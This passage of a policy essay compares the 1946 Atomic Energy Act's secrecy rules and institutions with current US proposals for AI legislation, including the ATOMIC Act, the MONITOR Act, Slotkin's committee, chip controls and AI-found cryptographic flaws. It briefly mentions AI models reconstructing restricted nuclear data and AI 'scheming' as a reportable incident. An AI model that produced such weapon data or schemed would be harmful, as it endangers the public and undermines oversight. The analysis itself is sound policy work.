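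The appeal court therefore never ruled, and the case never reached the Supreme Court. Warren's is the only court opinion to address the born secret doctrine directly, and as a trial judge's ruling it binds no other court. Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D* that the doctrine has gone almost unchallenged since. The government has had little reason to seek another test, because its suit signalled to foreign readers that Morland was on the right track and failed to keep the information secret.

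Prosecutors have used the Act mainly against insiders, and even then they often prefer the Espionage Act. Mark and Scher give the example of Ben-Ami Kadish, whom the government arrested in 2008 for passing documents to Israel. It charged him under espionage law, although some of the documents contained restricted data. But Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy engineer who tried to sell submarine reactor designs, pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiring to communicate restricted data. He got his information through his job, so his case did not raise the question raised in *The Progressive*.

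### Whether the secrecy worked

Eighty years after Hiroshima, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and there is no credible report that a terrorist group has built one. Mark and Scher suggest that the restricted data rules may be part of the reason. That is possible, but the rules came with controls on plutonium, enriched uranium and the plants that make them, and later with treaties and inspections. The effect of keeping designs secret is therefore very hard to separate from the effect of guarding the material.

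In 1964 Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California, hired two young physicists who had never worked on weapons and asked them to design an atomic bomb from published sources. It had to give them clearances, because anything they invented would be restricted data that they could not otherwise lawfully discuss. By 1967 the small team had a design that the laboratory's experts thought credible. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a bomb from public documents as a student project, and according to Zhang and Henderson the government classified his design. Nobody built either bomb. The two cases suggest that by the 1960s secrecy about the basic fission bomb was a modest obstacle for a country with trained physicists, and that getting the plutonium was a much larger one.

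Secrecy probably did more to slow the spread of hydrogen bombs and enrichment technology, where the engineering is harder and a wrong approach can waste years. Even so, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs by 1968, and no country is known to have built one because of Morland's article.

One of the better cases for scientific secrecy predates the Act. In 1940 Szilard and others in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite absorbs few neutrons and is therefore a good material for slowing them in a reactor. German physicists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Mark and Scher cite this as an early success. Some historians think that cost also pushed the Germans towards heavy water, but the withheld paper would at least have shown them their mistake. The secrecy was voluntary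 and involved a few dozen people who knew one another and feared the same enemy.

The harms of secrecy are easier to find than the benefits, though no easier to measure. The Commission released data slowly in its early years, and researchers often could not tell what they were allowed to publish or even discuss. Britain repeated work that its scientists had helped to begin. The power to release data worked best where secrecy had already lost much of its value. In 1955 the Commission released a great deal about reactors for a United Nations conference in Geneva, partly because other countries were by then learning the same things for themselves.

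The damage to public debate, already evident in the hydrogen bomb decision, lasted longer. Aryeh Neier, a former head of the American Civil Liberties Union, argued in 1980 that the same doctrine could hide accidents and pollution. He cited the Rocky Flats weapons plant near Denver, which had released plutonium over many years, and two crashes of bombers carrying hydrogen bombs. Most facts about contamination are not restricted data, and ordinary official secrecy explains much of what people near the plant did not know. But reporters could not easily find out which facts were restricted, and officials had good reason to interpret the category broadly.

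### When an AI model produces the data

A large language model can do what Morland did, but much faster, because it was trained on far more text than he had read and can combine facts from thousands of documents. If it uses only public facts to describe part of a weapon correctly, and the government has never released that information, the description is restricted data under the broad reading of the Act.

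Zhang and Henderson think that if a company runs its model on its own computers and can filter the answers, perhaps only the answers would be born secret. A company that releases the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot filter what users later get out of it, so they think the weights themselves might be restricted data from the moment training put the information into them. The statute gives this some support because it covers any object or information "involving or incorporating" restricted data. Its list of such objects even includes a "model", although Congress in 1946 meant a physical model.

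They also think that the government could subpoena a developer to examine its model, and could use the company's warnings against it. Anthropic, for example, wrote in October 2024 that it was substantially closer to the point where its models might pose real nuclear, biological or chemical risks. A prosecutor could cite such a statement as reason to believe that the model's output would cause harm. This could discourage companies from looking for nuclear knowledge in their models and publishing their concerns, because doing so would make them easier to prosecute.

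Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" of liability even when a model only synthesises public sources. That seems too high for criminal liability, because a prosecutor would have to prove what a person at the company believed, and Warren's relaxed treatment of belief came in a civil case that no higher court reviewed. An injunction against releasing a particular model is much more plausible. The government would still have to tell a court which answers were right, the same problem it had in 1979. Language models also produce wrong answers about weapons that sound confident, so an official who objected to one answer and ignored another would help readers tell which was right.

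The company's engineers, by contrast, cannot check whether an answer is restricted data unless they have clearances and know what the government is hiding. Zhang and Henderson therefore want the government to publish clear thresholds and set up a regular process for evaluating models, since private conversations with officials may suit a few large laboratories but not later, smaller developers. They also doubt that controlling information is the right tool if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets. The alternative would be to put more effort into guarding nuclear material, as the Livermore experiment also suggests.

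Some people would go further and make AI research itself secret by statute, on the model of section 10. Mark and Scher take this proposal seriously and see the Atomic Energy Act as its natural precedent, but they expect trouble in court. An order against publishing a classified AI paper would be a classic prior restraint, and the government would have to meet Stewart's test. In 1979 the government could point to Hiroshima and to hydrogen bomb tests. Mark and Scher observed in September 2025 that AI had not been shown to cause comparable destruction, and they found no clear precedent for stopping publication because of a speculative danger, even an existential one.

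Mark and Scher think a licensing system for releasing models would stand a better chance in court. Courts have accepted licences that affect speech if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, a judge can review them and the government has to justify a refusal. They also expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms that researchers write and discuss, but probably not a model's weights, which no human reads. If they are right, a government could more easily stop a company from releasing a dangerous model than stop a professor from explaining how to train one. Section 10 did not distinguish between objects and ideas, and the courts might have required Congress to do so if a case had reached a ruling on the question.

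### The ATOMIC Act

One bill in Congress already connects AI with restricted data. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, sponsor the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act*, or ATOMIC Act (H.R. 9965), which dates from 27 July 2026. It would have the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that looks after nuclear weapons, set up a programme to test advanced AI systems. The bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027.

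According to Deseret News (2026), the bill counts "the generation of restricted data" by itself as an "AI nuclear incident". It also counts technical help that would probably enable someone to make or acquire a nuclear weapon unlawfully. The other kinds are losing control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities; interference with a system by terrorists or foreign adversaries; and "scheming" by an AI system in connection with nuclear weapons or materials.

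The clause on restricted data applies regardless of intent. If a model produced such data for a curious student, that would be an incident even though nobody had meant harm or committed a crime. This use of the category is more workable than prosecution because it makes the output a reason to investigate. It also leaves the judgement to the national laboratories, whose staff are among the few people who can recognise a nuclear secret.

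The programme would last seven years. The department would report to Congress after the first year and annually after that, including on whether further laws were needed. According to the sponsors' announcement, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), the programme would be limited to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years. They would have to give the laboratories secure access and technical information, with protection for trade secrets. Deseret News reports that developers could also qualify by training a model with a very large amount of computing power.

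The two sponsors' offices describe the bill somewhat differently. Jacobs called its measures "common-sense guardrails", while Maloy's aide Andrew Caprio told Deseret News that testing was "not putting guardrails on it" and that limits were a matter for later. Caprio also argued that testing the largest companies would in effect cover smaller ones, because many smaller models are trained on the answers of large ones. That would hold only for models trained this way. A foreign developer, or one below the threshold that trained its model on technical papers it had chosen itself, could produce restricted data without any laboratory having tested the model.

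### Secret findings without a secrecy statute

Cryptography has no equivalent of section 10, although the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, has wanted something like it. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that publishing research on encryption might break export laws. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, considered asking Congress for new powers, but the idea had little political support, so he settled for a voluntary system in which researchers sent papers to the agency before publication. The system fell apart after about a decade, as businesses began to need encryption and the field outgrew the small group that had agreed to it.

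The question arose again on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also committed to strengthening the safeguards that keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

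By contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The December findings concern cryptography already in use, so the companies had a stronger reason to withhold them while users switched to newer standards. Both companies aim to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

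The arrangement resembles restricted data in that private researchers made the discoveries and the public is not allowed to see them, but the legal position is otherwise almost the reverse. No statute made the findings secret when the models produced them. The two companies remain free to publish them, and a mathematician elsewhere who found the same weakness would not have promised to keep it secret. The companies stressed that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this work, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries.

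Voluntary secrecy causes some of the same problems as statutory secrecy. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or explained how badly the weaknesses damaged them. Without these details, people online spread rumours that banks were days or weeks from disaster. Outsiders could not check the companies' reassurance, much as the senators of 1946 could not check what Groves told them about spies.

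It is also unclear how voluntary the secrecy will remain. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares the agency's private dealings with the companies to "a secret regulatory regime". Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, writes that by 7 December Reuters was reporting that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused work in this area and that the NSA was considering new rules. The agency might require security clearances and a first look at findings. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that the agency might also limit how commercial users of AI can search for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, large technology companies and independent experts told Geller (2026) that such controls would harm national security.

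The government could probably impose some of this by contract on companies that want its business or its secrets, as the Army did during the war. It would have much less control over a university mathematician with a rented computer. Secrecy under the 1946 Act could last for a time because the government also owned the plants and controlled the ore, and an enemy who learned the design still needed the plutonium. Exploiting a flaw in a cipher requires no rare material, so anyone who understands the flaw may be able to use it.

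If the NSA went to court to stop that mathematician from publishing, it would have no statute like the Atomic Energy Act to rely on. The existence of such a statute was one of Warren's two grounds for distinguishing the Pentagon Papers case. The NSA would also have to show immediate damage, and the defence could cite the companies' own assurance that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public".

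## The 1946 Act in the debate over AI law, 2023 to December 2026

People have proposed copying the secrecy rules of atomic law for AI. Since 2023 politicians, companies and researchers have also called for a committee of Congress like the Joint Committee, licences for dangerous systems, and limits on research. Some name the institutions of 1946, others draw on the 1954 Act or later treaties, and some propose much the same things without mentioning atomic energy.

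### A committee for AI

On 7 December 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed a committee on AI safety with members from both parties and both chambers. Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, reports that she modelled it on the Joint Committee. In a post that evening, Slotkin (2026) wrote that the new committee should have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry", as with nuclear energy in the 1940s.

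No committee can pass a law by itself, so she presumably means that AI bills would go to this committee, as atomic energy bills went to the Joint Committee. Today an AI bill goes to whichever committee covers its subject, such as commerce, the judiciary or the armed forces, so the chairmen of those committees would have to give up some power.

The Joint Committee also had little private industry to oversee in its first years. It oversaw the Commission, a government agency that was required to keep it informed without being asked. AI companies have no such duty, and a committee can subpoena them only for information it knows to ask for. Congress would therefore need either to put a similar duty on the companies or to create an agency that collects the information and passes it on. Slotkin's plan includes an oversight agency and an "AI Bill of Rights", according to McNamara (2026), *US Sen.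 Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects*.

The Joint Committee never had to write the first atomic energy law, because the Special Committee wrote the Act that created the Joint Committee and settled who would own the plants and the plutonium. Slotkin calls her committee part of the first step towards regulation, so it would do the Special Committee's job under the Joint Committee's name. The Special Committee was temporary and held weeks of open hearings, while the Joint Committee lasted three decades, met largely in private and came to promote the technology it oversaw.

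Other proposals are closer to the Special Committee. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, by the Center for American Progress, calls for a select committee, set up for a particular subject, with members from both chambers. The think tank is mainly worried about AI systems that do AI research themselves. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee in September, Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado suggested a select committee on 19 November in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the race for majority leader. The next day, the Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) that Senate Democrats were debating how best to regulate AI quickly in the next Congress.

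The letter, which Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published, does not mention atomic energy. The committee he proposes would be weaker than the Special Committee the Senate created in 1945, because it would "complement" the existing committees, which would presumably keep their bills. The Special Committee took atomic energy bills away from the Senate Military Affairs Committee. Hickenlooper also presents his committee as a way of "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust", which would make it harder to find a senior Republican who would defend the committee's bill against his own party, as Vandenberg did.

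Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, prefers a bipartisan commission with members from government and the private sector. She cites as precedents the commissions that followed the Cold War and the attacks of September 2001. A commission can recruit people who understand the subject, and it does not have to fight existing committees over jurisdiction. But it can only make recommendations, so Congress would still have to refer its proposals to committees and pass them.

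### Licences and bans

The 1946 Act licensed activities that Congress was willing to allow under conditions and banned the rest. The Human Control Over AI Act planned by Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, is closer to a ban. It would forbid self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties, according to a CNBC report cited in Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026).

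The closest parallel in the 1946 Act is the ban on industrial exchange with other countries until Congress found the safeguards effective. Congress never made that finding, but it relaxed the ban in 1951 and 1954, after the Soviet Union had the bomb. A ban that lasts until safeguards exist can easily become permanent if nobody can agree on which safeguards would be enough, or it can end for reasons unrelated to safety. Khanna's supporters could accept the risk of a permanent ban, since they would rather have no self-improving AI than an unsafe version.

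Among the bills before Congress, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closer to a licence. The news site Transformer reported in December 2026 that the bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The Commission's control under the 1946 Act began earlier, when someone wanted to build a reactor or make plutonium, long before anything was for sale. A company can use an unreleased model in its own laboratory for months, and AI systems would do research there, which is the danger that worries the Center for American Progress. An advantage of licensing release is that officials can test a finished model, whereas licensing training would require them to judge a system that does not yet exist.

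### Limits on research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would go much further. It would halt progress, perhaps for decades, towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing it.

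The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Runs of more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. To enforce these limits, the coalition would track the specialised chips used for AI. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

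The 1946 Act's exemption for small research facilities also depended on the size of the work rather than its purpose.

The treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify, even if that research needs few chips, because better algorithms let developers get more from the same hardware. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to find banned research. The 1946 Act contained no comparable ban. It controlled what physicists could own and publish, but it directed the Commission to support independent research and did not forbid anyone to think about bomb design. The May–Johnson bill is a closer precedent because it would have put research under a commission's control, and that provision was a major cause of the scientists' revolt.

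Scher and colleagues concede that bans are usually a poor way to handle a dangerous technology and that there is no political will for the one they propose. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the ban. The restrictions will seem modest to readers who accept that figure and think a ban would lower the risk, but readers who doubt either point will see a government deciding which ideas people may work on.

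### The monopoly of 1946 and the licensed industry of 1954

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made atomic energy a government monopoly, and the 1954 Act opened it to licensed companies. Because the two Acts support nearly opposite conclusions about AI, an appeal to "the Atomic Energy Act" is ambiguous unless the speaker gives the year.

Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, make the clearest argument from the later 1954 Act in *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025). They credit the Act with letting companies commercialise nuclear technology under a single federal regulator, and with helping the United States to lead in its civilian and military uses. They conclude that a country facing a powerful rival needs "a centralized, clear regulatory environment" that encourages business.

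The record is more mixed than that, since private reactors came slowly and the single regulator also promoted the industry. States also kept some power under central regulation. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new nuclear plants on economic grounds, although it left radiation safety to the federal government. Anyone who wants to replace many state AI laws with one federal law would have to decide which powers the states keep.

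The argument also combines civilian and military technology, which the 1954 Act treated separately. Congress allowed private ownership of power reactors but kept bombs a government monopoly, so American leadership in weapons owed little to commercial freedom. Lawmakers could separate the two because a power station and a warhead are different objects. A single AI model may help a doctor read a scan and also help someone attack a hospital's computers, so a law that licensed the first use and reserved the second for the government would have to regulate what users ask the model to do.

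Proposals that resemble the 1946 monopoly usually concern national programmes or international bodies. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. It would imitate the wartime project's funding and urgency, but it would not necessarily close the field to private companies, which Congress did with atomic energy in 1946. Some researchers have also revived the Acheson–Lilienthal report, a State Department plan of March 1946 under which an international authority would have owned the dangerous parts of atomic energy everywhere.

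### How scholars use the comparison

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She sorts them into four groups: early attempts to control the technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The review does not discuss the 1946 Act. The works it covers on the 1940s are mostly about scientists' secrecy, Soviet spying and failed plans for international control. Those on domestic law cover safety rules, liability and accident reporting in the later nuclear power industry.

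Hatz finds that most of these authors are not looking for a law to copy. Some take concepts from nuclear strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction to a world in which rival states could sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects. Others look for warnings, such as the Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control that grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal report. On one reading, the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Still others use the history to make bold proposals respectable by showing that serious people once considered them.

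On this view, critics who list the differences between AI and uranium do not discredit the comparison, because a warning can be useful precisely where the two technologies differ. This describes the scholarship fairly but is less helpful to legislators, because Slotkin is proposing a committee with specific powers, and whether it would work depends on how far the conditions of 1946 still hold. Hatz also chose works that explicitly use nuclear history to learn about AI, so her sample was likely to include people who found the comparison useful.

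The same review finds that earlier works tended to cover the discovery of fission and the first attempts to control it, while more recent ones often cover later institutions and treaties. Hatz suggests that AI is developing so fast that a part of nuclear history may stop being the most relevant one before researchers can finish studying it.

### Who owns the technology

In 1945 the government owned the atomic plants and had paid for nearly all of the atomic program. Congress had to decide which part of the government would run the plants, and the companies with the most to lose were contractors who expected to be paid either way. By contrast, private companies funded by investors own the leading AI models. Hatz lists private industry's dominance among the differences scholars raise most often.

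A monopoly on the 1946 model would also require the government to pay just compensation for the property it took, as sections 5 and 11 of the Act provided. There was little private property to buy in 1946, but compensating AI companies would be enormously expensive, and they would contest the amount in court for years.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that this objection applies only to the government monopoly. The 1954 Act regulated private owners, as do the laws on medicines and aircraft. Private ownership makes one part of regulation easier, because an agency that doesn't run the laboratories has less reason to excuse them. But AI companies have a lot of property to defend, and the patent fight of 1946 showed how bitterly Congress can argue over property even when an industry barely exists.

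### Whether there is a material to control

Atomic law worked largely because a bomb needed uranium-235 or plutonium, which only large plants could make. Advanced chips are a partial equivalent for AI. Scher and colleagues argue that controlling chips is practical because frontier developers need thousands of expensive, specialised ones and few companies can make them. Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of how inspectors verify arms control agreements, also in Hatz's review, concludes that verifying an AI treaty might pose problems no worse than those inspectors have already solved for nuclear weapons, if governments concentrate on hardware and prepare in time.

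Chips are harder to find than plutonium because they are not radioactive. A more serious difficulty is that a trained model can be copied. The amount of plutonium a thief steals limits how many bombs he can make, but he can copy a stolen model onto as many computers as are available to run it. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling AI through chips, acknowledge that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

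The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability also keeps falling as methods improve. Better design can reduce the plutonium needed for a bomb only to a rough minimum set by physics, so a rule about bomb quantities could stand for decades. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the limit in their proposed treaty to become more capable over time, perhaps much more, and write that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. Some existing models had already exceeded the limit when they wrote, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which they estimate used about four times as much computation as the treaty would allow.

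Controlling chips could therefore gain time, as controlling ore did, but a legislature would have to keep adjusting the threshold or add limits on research, which bring their own problems.

### Whether the public has seen the danger

Everyone in Congress had seen photographs of Hiroshima, so senators who disagreed about the military's role and patents could still accept that someone had to control the bomb. Several of the scholars in Hatz's review argue that AI lacks any comparable event and that governments do not agree on how dangerous it is. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the plans for international control, think that the shock of the bomb briefly made extreme proposals respectable. If they are right, a similar law on AI might not pass until after a disaster.

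Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI and 74 per cent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Many of those leaders have asked for regulation themselves. Baird thinks this should settle whether the government needs to act, since industries rarely warn that their own products could cause a catastrophe.

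The poll shows wide support for doing something, but "guardrails" could mean anything from a warning label to Khanna's ban. People who fear losing their jobs and people who fear extinction may both answer yes. Hiroshima gave Congress a much more specific danger to legislate about, but important facts remained in dispute, including how many people radiation had killed, and senators still had to decide what kind of commission to create. A public demonstration of a danger makes it easier to pass a law, but the law isn't necessarily better as a result.

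### What legislators can learn

The senators of 1945 had to learn nuclear physics while the Army withheld some of the information they needed. A committee on AI would have some advantages, since much of the research is public, independent experts are easy to find, and members can use the products themselves. Companies keep their unreleased models and safety results private, but the committee could obtain those by subpoena more easily than the Special Committee could obtain Groves's secrets.

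AI is also a harder subject because its developers cannot explain their own systems as well as Condon could explain fission. He could tell the senators why uranium-235 splits and uranium-238 mostly does not, and that explanation would still be correct the next year. Scher and colleagues describe a model's inner workings as effectively opaque to people and write that no one can say with certainty why it made a particular choice. Even the leading experts might be unable to tell a senator how a new model will behave.

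That supports the kind of committee Luján and Slotkin want, with its own staff and institutional memory, because a subject with so few settled answers needs continuous attention. It also supports Baird's proposal to place independent reviewers inside the companies immediately. Drawing on the 1940s, Zaidi and Dafoe warn that secrecy can badly damage deliberation within a government. An AI committee that learned about companies' models only in closed session might know more than the Senate did in 1945 and still be unable to explain its votes.

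### What could happen in 302 days

Truman signed the 1946 Act 302 days after the May–Johnson bill was introduced. Atomic technology hardly advanced in that time, so what senators learned about it in November 1945 was still true when the Senate voted in June. The Army still had its two wartime bomb designs, and Hanford was producing less plutonium at the end of the period than at the beginning.

AI changes much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model fails half the time. In November 2026 it estimated that this horizon, measured largely on software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that rate, it would grow about 6.8-fold in 302 days. If the best public models had a time horizon of 27 hours when a bill was introduced, it would be about 180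 hours, or four and a half working weeks, when the president signed it.

| Period in atomic history | Days | Growth in AI time horizons over the same period |
|---|---|---|
| May–Johnson bill introduced to McMahon bill introduced | 78 | 1.6 times |
| McMahon bill introduced to signing of the 1946 Act | 224 | 4.1 times |
| May–Johnson bill introduced to signing | 302 | 6.8 times |
| Hiroshima to the Commission's takeover | 513 | 26 times |

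The calculation assumes a steady rate, so it is unreliable over long periods. Over eight years, the time between the 1946 Act and its replacement, it would give growth of more than a hundred million times. A longer time horizon also doesn't necessarily mean more danger, and a model whose time horizon is seven times as long may not require a different law. But if legislators fixed a list of risky abilities in the first month, they would probably have to rewrite it before the final vote.

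Congress could deal with fast progress in AI by writing a law that sets out institutions and powers and leaves the technical limits to an agency. Groves, Bush and Conant defended the May–Johnson bill on similar grounds, and its critics objected to giving future commissioners so much discretion. Fast progress strengthens the case for delegation but doesn't answer that objection, so Congress would have to rely more on other checks, such as courts, public reports and the power to remove officials.

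The longer debate of 1945–46 was also safer than a similar one on AI would be, because the Army controlled the plants while Congress argued and no private company could build a bomb. AI companies would go on training new models during the hearings unless something stopped them.

Slotkin's proposed pause would fill that gap. Besides the committee, she wants an immediate halt to developing the most advanced models, building data centres and selling powerful chips to China. Slotkin (2026), in *Now is the moment for action*, asks for guardrails "Now. Not in a year or two." A president could probably restrict the chip sales by executive action, because Congress has already passed a law on export controls. A general ban on training models or building data centres would almost certainly need a new statute, for the reasons that made Truman's seizure of the steel mills unlawful. Congress would then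 have to pass the pause quickly to gain time for a careful law, and the president would have to sign it. Truman had asked for legislation, but President Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development, according to an Associated Press story carried by the same outlet on the day that Keith reported Luján's proposal.

Congress can move quickly. Roosevelt signed the First War Powers Act, which was also temporary, eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. A short law on AI could freeze the largest training runs, or require outside reviewers as Baird suggests, for a fixed period while a committee held hearings. The expiry date would limit the damage from a badly written law, but it would also give opponents a reason to stall until the law lapsed.

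Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause in the United States alone might buy only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, well short of 302 days. They use the figure to argue for an agreement with China, but supporters of faster development could use it to argue against any pause. Both sides would have to consider that the gap may have changed since then.

Congress could instead pass a permanent law sooner and require itself to revise it. In the 1946 Act, Congress wrote that the law would need revision and let the Commission add new materials to the definition of fissionable material, but it set no date for a review. An AI law could set one and let a regulator change technical limits in the meantime. A delay before the law took effect would matter as much as a delay in passing it. According to Transformer, most of the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that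 would put government evaluators inside AI companies, would not take effect for 18 months. At METR's rate, time horizons would double five times in that period, so the evaluators would start work on models with time horizons 32 times as long as those of the models available when Congress voted.
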